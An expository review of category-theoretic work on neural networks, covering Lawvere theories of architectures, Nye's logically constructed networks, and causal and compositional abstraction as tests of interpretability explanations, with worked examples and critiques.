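The first item is the reason for using more than equations. Every equation is true in a model with a single element, so a theory made only of equations can't ensure that R contains 256 different numbers. The axiom that everything in R is the first number, or the second, or the third, and so on, requires "or". It also requires R to be finite, which is why Pugh and colleagues work with the rounded numbers that computers use.

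A model of this theory assigns a specific value to each of w₁, w₂ and b, and any values are allowed. This gives 256³ models, or about 16.8 million, each a network of this architecture. Ignoring rounding, three of them behave as follows on inputs of 0 and 1.

| w₁, w₂, b | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x₁ and x₂ |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₁ and not x₂ |
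| 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

Datasets are also models of a theory. That theory keeps the numbers and adds a set N of examples and two functions, one that gives each example's inputs and one that gives its output. A functor ι from the category of this theory to the category of the network's theory translates between them. It sends N to the set of all pairs of numbers, the first function to the identity, and the second to the formula for y. A particular network is a functor M from the category of the network's theory to sets. Applying ι and then M gives a functor from the category of the dataset theory to sets, which is a dataset.

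For the first network in the table, this dataset has 65,536 rows, one for each pair of numbers, including the four entries shown above. So "inference" here means producing the whole table of answers at once. Pugh and colleagues prove that composition with ι gives the right table for every dense feed-forward network. For deeper networks, they join the theories of single layers so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

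The theory can also include axioms about the weights. The equation w₁ = w₂ ties two weights together and leaves 65,536 (256²) models. An equation such as w₂ = 0 removes a connection. With equations of these two kinds, the construction covers sparse and convolutional networks. Transformers would need an extension, because attention multiplies activations together.

### A theory of the architecture and a theory of the domain

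The weights of the third network in the table could have been chosen at random. The network still satisfies every axiom of the theory, as the other two do, because the theory consists of facts about arithmetic and about how the layer combines its inputs. Pugh and colleagues do not dwell on this, but it follows from their definitions. Being a model of this theory is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything from training.

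A theory of the domain describes the subject of the task. For addition on a clock, it could consist of the group axioms and the equation x + y = y + x. For orbits, it would be Newton's laws. A network can start to satisfy such a theory during training. For example, Nanda and colleagues' transformer satisfied the theory of its architecture throughout training, but its answers followed the laws of modular addition on nearly all inputs only after it grokked.

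The two kinds of theory can overlap. If the designer ties the weights so that w₁ = w₂, then swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes y, because addition and multiplication don't depend on order at this point in the formula. The law "x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable" is then a theorem about the architecture, like the swap equation for the two-pixel layer. Pugh and colleagues call an architecture a hypothesis about the structure of the data, which describes this case well. A dataset in which (1, 0) gives 1 and (0, 1) gives 0 refutes the hypothesis, and training can't make the tied network fit it.

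Most architectures don't encode such a clear assumption about their domain. Without the equation, the theory of the two-input network allows both "x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ and not x₂", so the training data must determine which one the network learns.

Pugh and colleagues hope to describe training as extending a dataset to a model of the more constrained theory. Earlier work represents error minimisation as a Kan extension, the best available way to extend one functor along another. Judging which extension is best requires a way to compare an imperfect model with the data. In the setting where Pugh and colleagues prove their theorems, the only natural transformations are reversible, and these relate two models only when they are the same apart from the names of their elements. A network that is wrong in one row of its table therefore counts only as different from the dataset, just like a network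 that is wrong in every row. They say that future work needs other transformations between models, or perhaps another logic.

### Building networks from the laws of logic

In *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, Logan Nye works in the other direction, from a theory to a network. The theory is a system of logic with finitely many connectives and axioms. The construction has three steps:

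1. Turn the connectives and axioms into a Lawvere theory.
2. Assign to each connective a function with adjustable weights. Every axiom then becomes an equation that the weights must satisfy.
3. Build a layer for each connective and wire the layers together in the same way as the formula to be evaluated.

For propositional logic, where 1 is true and 0 is false, the functions are

- x and y: σ(β(x + y − 1.5));
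- x or y: σ(β(x + y − 0.5));
- not x: σ(β(1 − 2x)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and β sets how steep it is. The thresholds lie halfway between the cases they separate. For "and", the sum x + y is 2 if both inputs are true and at most 1 otherwise, so the threshold is 1.5. With β = 10, the unit gives 0.993 for two true inputs and 0.007 for one true and one false. The error on inputs of exactly 0 or 1 is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which shrinks quickly as β grows.

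A circuit made of these units will evaluate a formula correctly if β is large, but engineers have long known how to build logic gates from threshold units. Nye's more interesting claim is that the axioms hold by construction, which he says makes "logical violations mathematically impossible". His own error bounds show that this is true only in the limit of infinite β. For example, the distributive law requires "A and (B or C)" to equal "(A and B) or (A and C)", but if A and B are true, C is false and β = 10, the first expression gives 0.9928 and the second 0.9933.

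That difference is harmless, but other cases are worse. In Boolean logic "x and x" equals x. The "and" unit turns two inputs of 0.5 into 0.007, and a larger β makes this discrepancy slightly bigger. An uncertain image classifier would give such a unit inputs like 0.5. Different weights wouldn't help, because σ never reaches 0 or 1, so no unit of this form satisfies the law exactly even when x is 1. Nye proposes to train networks by a version of gradient descent that moves only among weights satisfying all the axioms, but no weights make these units satisfy all the laws of Boolean logic.

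The distributive law raises a further problem in Para, the setting for functions with weights that categorical deep learning uses. One side of the law has one "and" unit and the other has two, so they have different sets of weights and can't be the same arrow. They become comparable only after a copy map gives both "and" units the same weights. Gavranović and colleagues used lax algebras to handle this. Nye also ties the weights in his example, but his general proof requires plain equality.

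### One architecture for each theory?

The main claim of *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* is a one-to-one correspondence between logical theories and neural architectures, but its proof establishes a much narrower result. The proof fixes one theory and defines a "structurally logical" network as one that has layers for that theory's connectives, and weights that satisfy its axioms. It then shows that such networks correspond to models of the theory in Para, which is close to restating the definition. It never compares different theories or starts from an architecture that was not already labelled with a theory.

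The broader claim also faces a difficulty, because one theory in Lawvere's sense can lead to two architectures. One can state Boolean logic with "and", "or" and "not", or with the single connective "not both". Each set of connectives can define the other, so both statements give the same Lawvere theory, as with the two ways of stating the theory of groups. But step 3 builds a layer for each connective. The network built from the first statement computes "x and y" with one unit, while the network built from the second needs two in succession, one for "not both" and another to negate the result. Counting the two statements as different theories would restore the correspondence here, but it would then depend on notation.

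The guarantee would be limited even if the construction worked perfectly. A network built for Boolean logic need not be commutative as a whole, although Nye writes that it cannot learn a function that violates commutativity, whatever the data. Its "and" unit treats its two inputs alike, but the network can also compute "x and not y", a Boolean formula whose value can change when x and y are swapped. Formulas with these connectives can express all 16 functions of two truth values, and the laws of logic don't determine which one describes the patients, molecules or road signs that the network is supposed to reason about. Those laws are a theory of the connectives, and a theory of the domain would need additional axioms.

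Nye allows other logics in the construction, including modal and many-valued ones, and suggests adding special-purpose rules such as a logic of chemical bonds. A designer who already had such rules could build them in, as with the tied weights. The network would then not need to learn the rules in training, and would be useful mainly for combining them with perception.

Nye's paper is a single-author preprint with no journal or conference listed. It gives a training algorithm but reports no experiments, and it leaves the practical difficulties of scaling and optimisation to future work. A small first test could be to train a network of these units and an ordinary network of the same size on formulas with a few variables, then compare their errors on longer formulas and on inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1.

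## Category theory as a test of explanations

Some researchers use category theory to define when an explanation fits an already trained network. Most of this work builds on causal abstraction, which requires that interventions on the network and on a proposed algorithm have matching effects.

### String diagrams and Markov categories

A string diagram shows variables as wires and processes as boxes with wires going in and out. Boxes can be connected in sequence or placed side by side, and a category is monoidal if its arrows combine in both ways. In a Markov category, a wire can also fork, which copies a value, or stop, which discards it. Copying a value and then discarding one copy changes nothing. Sets and functions form a Markov category, as do finite sets and random processes, where each input gives a probability for each output.

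Tossing a coin and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, whereas tossing two coins can also give one of each. A box is deterministic if running it once and copying the output is the same as copying the input and running the box on each copy. Every box in an ordinary trained network passes this test.

### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, start from a directed graph without cycles that shows which variables directly influence which. Each variable has a wire and one box, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes. The diagrams built from these boxes form a category. A causal model is a functor from this category to a Markov category, such as the category of sets, where it assigns each wire a set of values and each box a function. Intervening on a variable deletes its box and leaves its wire open,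 so the experimenter can choose the variable's value.

For example, a small network checks whether two whole numbers from 0 to 9 are equal:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁);
- y = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂).

The proposed algorithm has three variables. X is the pair of numbers, D is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, and the answer is Y = 1 − D.

To compare the two, we need a functor ι that translates the algorithm's diagrams into diagrams of the network. It sends X to the two input wires, D to the wires of h₁ and h₂ together, and Y to y. It sends the box for D to a diagram that gives each hidden unit a copy of both inputs.

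We also need a natural transformation τ that translates values. Here τ_X and τ_Y change nothing, and τ_D takes (h₁, h₂) to 0 if both are 0 and to 1 otherwise. Englberger and Dhami require the components of τ to be deterministic, so the translation can't add randomness.

The naturality condition for Y is

τ_Y(y) = 1 − τ_D(h₁, h₂).

If the inputs are 7 and 4, the hidden units are 3 and 0. Running the network and then translating gives y = max(0, 1 − 3 − 0) = 0. Translating first gives D = 1, and the algorithm outputs 1 − 1 = 0. The two routes must agree for all 100 settings of the two units, and they do, because y is 1 only when both units are 0.

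A wrong hypothesis can fail this test. Suppose someone thinks the network uses only whether the first number is larger, and they read this off by checking if h₁ is positive. The settings (0, 0) and (0, 3) then translate to the same value, but the network outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no rule for computing Y from that value can match both outputs.

Checking one such square for each variable of the algorithm is enough, because the condition then holds for every diagram built from the boxes. Englberger and Dhami's main theorem is that, for models with probabilities, their definition is equivalent to agreement under all interventions.

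In this definition, τ may merge values only if they have the same effects. Englberger and Dhami also define a reversed version that merges values with the same causes. In their example, a campaign shows adverts to 100 voters. A group's total vote can replace the individual votes if, once we know the total, knowing the adverts doesn't help us work out who voted which way.

### Implementing an algorithm

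An abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction, so causal models form a category with abstractions as its arrows. For any algorithm A, the objects of the slice category over A are the arrows that end at A, so each object is a model together with a particular way of translating it into A. Englberger and Dhami say that a network implements A if it is an object of this slice category.

One network can supply several objects, because it may translate into A in several ways. For example, Méloux and colleagues found the same algorithm in different places in an XOR network.

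The slice category also has arrows between implementations. For example, one unit d = |x₁ − x₂|, with y = max(0, 1 − d), can replace the two hidden units above. Adding h₁ and h₂ translates the original network into this simpler one. Checking whether d is 0 then translates the simpler network into the algorithm, and the two translations compose to give τ_D.

If A has only an input and an output, its slice contains every network that gives the right answers. How informative it is to say that a network implements A therefore depends on A's intermediate variables. Englberger and Dhami use this two-variable model to represent a task, and describe the search for circuits as a search for simpler models that still perform the task.

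In these examples, each variable corresponds to its own group of units. But networks often store a concept as a direction across many units, and may store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. Setting all three concepts to 1 gives the same activations as setting them all to 0, because the three directions cancel, so the concepts can't all vary independently. Englberger and Dhami allow for this by dropping the requirement that a group of variables' possible states be all the combinations of their separate values. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as many features, with only a few active at a time. On their account, its purpose is to find an abstraction where the concepts are separate variables again, but this doesn't show that any autoencoder succeeds.

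### Queries and mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, also define abstractions as natural transformations, but apply them to queries. A query is a question about a model, such as how the output depends on D when someone sets D from outside. Different sets of queries give different definitions of causal abstraction, including several that researchers already used.

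The conclusion about a network can depend on which queries are used. "Do" queries can set a group of units to any values, while interchange queries can set them only to values that some input produces. Suppose the last step of the network above were y = max(0, 1 − |h₁ − h₂|).

| h₁, h₂ | Original y | Altered y | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
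| 3, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At least one of the two units is 0 for every input, so copying both units' values from another input never sets both to 3. The altered network therefore passes every interchange test but fails the stricter test. The failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants to explain the network's answers to real inputs.

Lorenz and Tull also distinguish abstractions that match the answers to queries from abstractions that match each step of the algorithm to a diagram of network parts. They call the second kind "mechanism-level" and say that Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a necessary fix, is of this kind. That definition is therefore stricter than the usual one.

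For deterministic models, they prove that an abstraction that matches all "do" queries is also mechanism-level exactly when the units that stand for one variable do not influence the units for another by a route that bypasses the second variable's direct causes. They leave open whether every useful abstraction meets this condition.

An explanation can leave out more variables when the model is deterministic than when it is random. Englberger and Dhami don't let an algorithm omit a variable that directly influences two of the others, which is awkward for networks, where most units feed many units in the next layer. Lorenz and Tull's theorem allows such omissions when the model is deterministic. If a hidden unit feeds two later ones, the algorithm can compute each of those directly from the input, because running a deterministic step twice gives the same result as running it once and copying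 the result. If the step were random, the two runs could give different results, and the later units would then be computed from different values of the hidden unit.

### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in the workshop paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, ask how to divide a network into parts. They give a model a syntax, which is a string diagram of its parts, and a semantics, which is the set of functions or matrices that implement those parts. A functor maps each part to its function or matrix.

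An interpretation consists of two maps into a collection of terms that people understand. I_S explains each part of the diagram, and I_C explains each function. They must satisfy

I_S = I_C ∘ ·.

If I_S labels a part "edge detector" but I_C describes its matrix as averaging brightness, the condition fails.

This condition excludes very little by itself. Given any way of explaining functions, we can define I_S so that the equation holds. If we start with labels for the parts instead, a suitable I_C exists as long as parts with the same function have the same label. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that calling every part "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, so they add two measures.

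The first is faithfulness, which requires that each part's function can be reconstructed from its explanation with an error of at most some chosen ε. They measure the error part by part because a small error in the final output would show only that the explanation predicts the network's answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly distinguishes behaviourally faithful explanations, whose outputs match the network's, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate values match too.

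A complete copy of the weights would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing, so the other measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. Gauderis and colleagues set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. They have no direct way to count the bits in a human explanation, so they instead add up three terms: one for describing the diagram, one for describing each part's function, and one for explaining those functions to a person.

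They prove that this sum is never smaller than the length of the explanation, but it can be far larger. The sum includes all the network's weights, while an explanation such as "The network checks whether two numbers are equal" is short however many weights there are. Reducing the sum therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation.

### Compressive refinement

A refinement replaces a model's diagram with another that computes the same overall function. It is compressive if describing the new diagram and its parts' functions takes no more bits in total than before. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

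| Description of the classifier | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| A hidden layer that both the animal part and the colour part use | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| A hidden layer that only the animal part uses | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

Disconnecting the colour part from the hidden layer removes eight weights and a wire, which saves 80 bits. The classifier's answers stay the same only if those eight weights contributed nothing. In that case, the new diagram shows that the classifier computes animals and colours separately.

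Once only the animal part uses the hidden layer, we can shorten the description further by multiplying its two matrices into one with 64 weights. The whole classifier then has 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, totalling 1,136 bits. The shortest description here has fewer parts than the previous one, so compression doesn't always mean dividing a network more finely.

Gauderis and colleagues also use refinement to compare existing methods. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time with sparse features and has to match each layer separately, so it misses mechanisms spread over several layers. Attribution graphs, such as the one for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, have to match only the overall result. They can therefore show mechanisms that cross layers, but they make it harder to tell which part of the original network does what.

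Their only numerical example, the classifier, is hypothetical. They do not refine a trained network, though they suggest tensor networks could make the search practical. Englberger and Dhami report no experiments either. The closest practical test is probably the accuracy proofs by Wu and colleagues for networks that multiply group elements. Wu and colleagues did not use this framework, but they also favored explanations that saved work.

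### Explanatory optimism

A short description can still be hard to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a compressed zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. An untrained network is an extreme case. The few lines of code that generated its random weights, together with the random seed, describe it exactly but don't help anyone understand what it computes.

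The hope that compression will lead to understanding rests on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's generalisation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this conjecture is true. One reason to believe it is that networks generalise by exploiting regularities in their data that come from regularities in the world, and people understand the world by finding the same kind of regularities. The networks that add modulo a prime fit the conjecture well, since they use trigonometry that people already knew. Go looks less promising if Lillicrap and Kording are right that playing it well takes too many rules to fit in a short list.

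Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, that most of the important behaviour is understandable, and say that none of their formal results assumes even this. They show that a refinement improves the total as long as it saves at least as many bits as it adds to explaining the parts to a person. For example, the step that disconnected the colour part meets this condition if the new parts take at most 80 more bits to explain.

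They also propose choosing a code in which a model with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. Every compressive refinement then improves the explanation, almost by definition. The difficult part is finding the code, and they give no way to measure in bits how hard something is for a person to understand. They add that if no refinement shortens the description in such a code, this indicates that the parts have no simpler interpretation. However, the search might have missed a good refinement.

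### Does any algorithm still fit any network?

Englberger and Dhami don't discuss Sutter and colleagues' theorem that unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The basic version of Englberger and Dhami's definition avoids the problem by giving each variable its own group of actual units. But it misses any variable that a network spreads over units it also uses for other variables.

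Lorenz and Tull's definition of distributed abstraction can capture such variables. A distributed abstraction consists of a reversible function applied to the network's variables, followed by an ordinary abstraction of the result. The function must keep the inputs separate from everything else and must not create loops, but it can be arbitrarily complicated. The theorem's maps treat each layer separately, so they seem to satisfy both conditions. Requiring the squares to commute doesn't rule these maps out, because they are built to make the squares commute. But the theorem covers only interchange interventions, so it leaves open whether every algorithm would also pass a test that sets variables to arbitrary values.

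Description length does limit the map. A layer of 16 units, the size in Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, has 2¹²⁸ possible states if each activation takes 8 bits. Specifying an arbitrary reversible map between those states takes about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits, while a linear map has 256 weights and takes 2,048 bits at the same precision. The huge lookup table in the theorem's proof would therefore have a longer description than almost any other explanation.

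The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained are much shorter, since each is a neural network with a limited number of weights. Description length does not rule these maps out, but it counts their length as part of the explanation. If the map and the algorithm together take more bits than the original weights, the explanation hasn't compressed anything. Below that point, there is no obvious cutoff for how short an explanation must be.

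The number of bits also depends on the language. In a network that adds modulo 113, a wave over all 113 numbers takes 904 bits as a list of 8-bit values, but only 24 bits, for the frequency, strength and phase, in a language with a term for cosine. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency until researchers ordered the numbers by exponent. Before then, a test based on description length could have rejected the correct explanation because the language had no short way to state it. Someone could also make a bad explanation look good by adding a short term for its complicated map, so researchers should choose the language before they see the results.

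Causal abstraction usually starts with a guessed algorithm and then looks for a map that makes it fit. In reply to the theorem, Gauderis and colleagues propose first searching for a short decomposition of the network, then extracting candidate algorithms from it and testing those with interventions. This gives researchers less freedom to fit a favourite hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Some of the XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found may well have equally short descriptions, in which case length would give no reason to prefer one over another.
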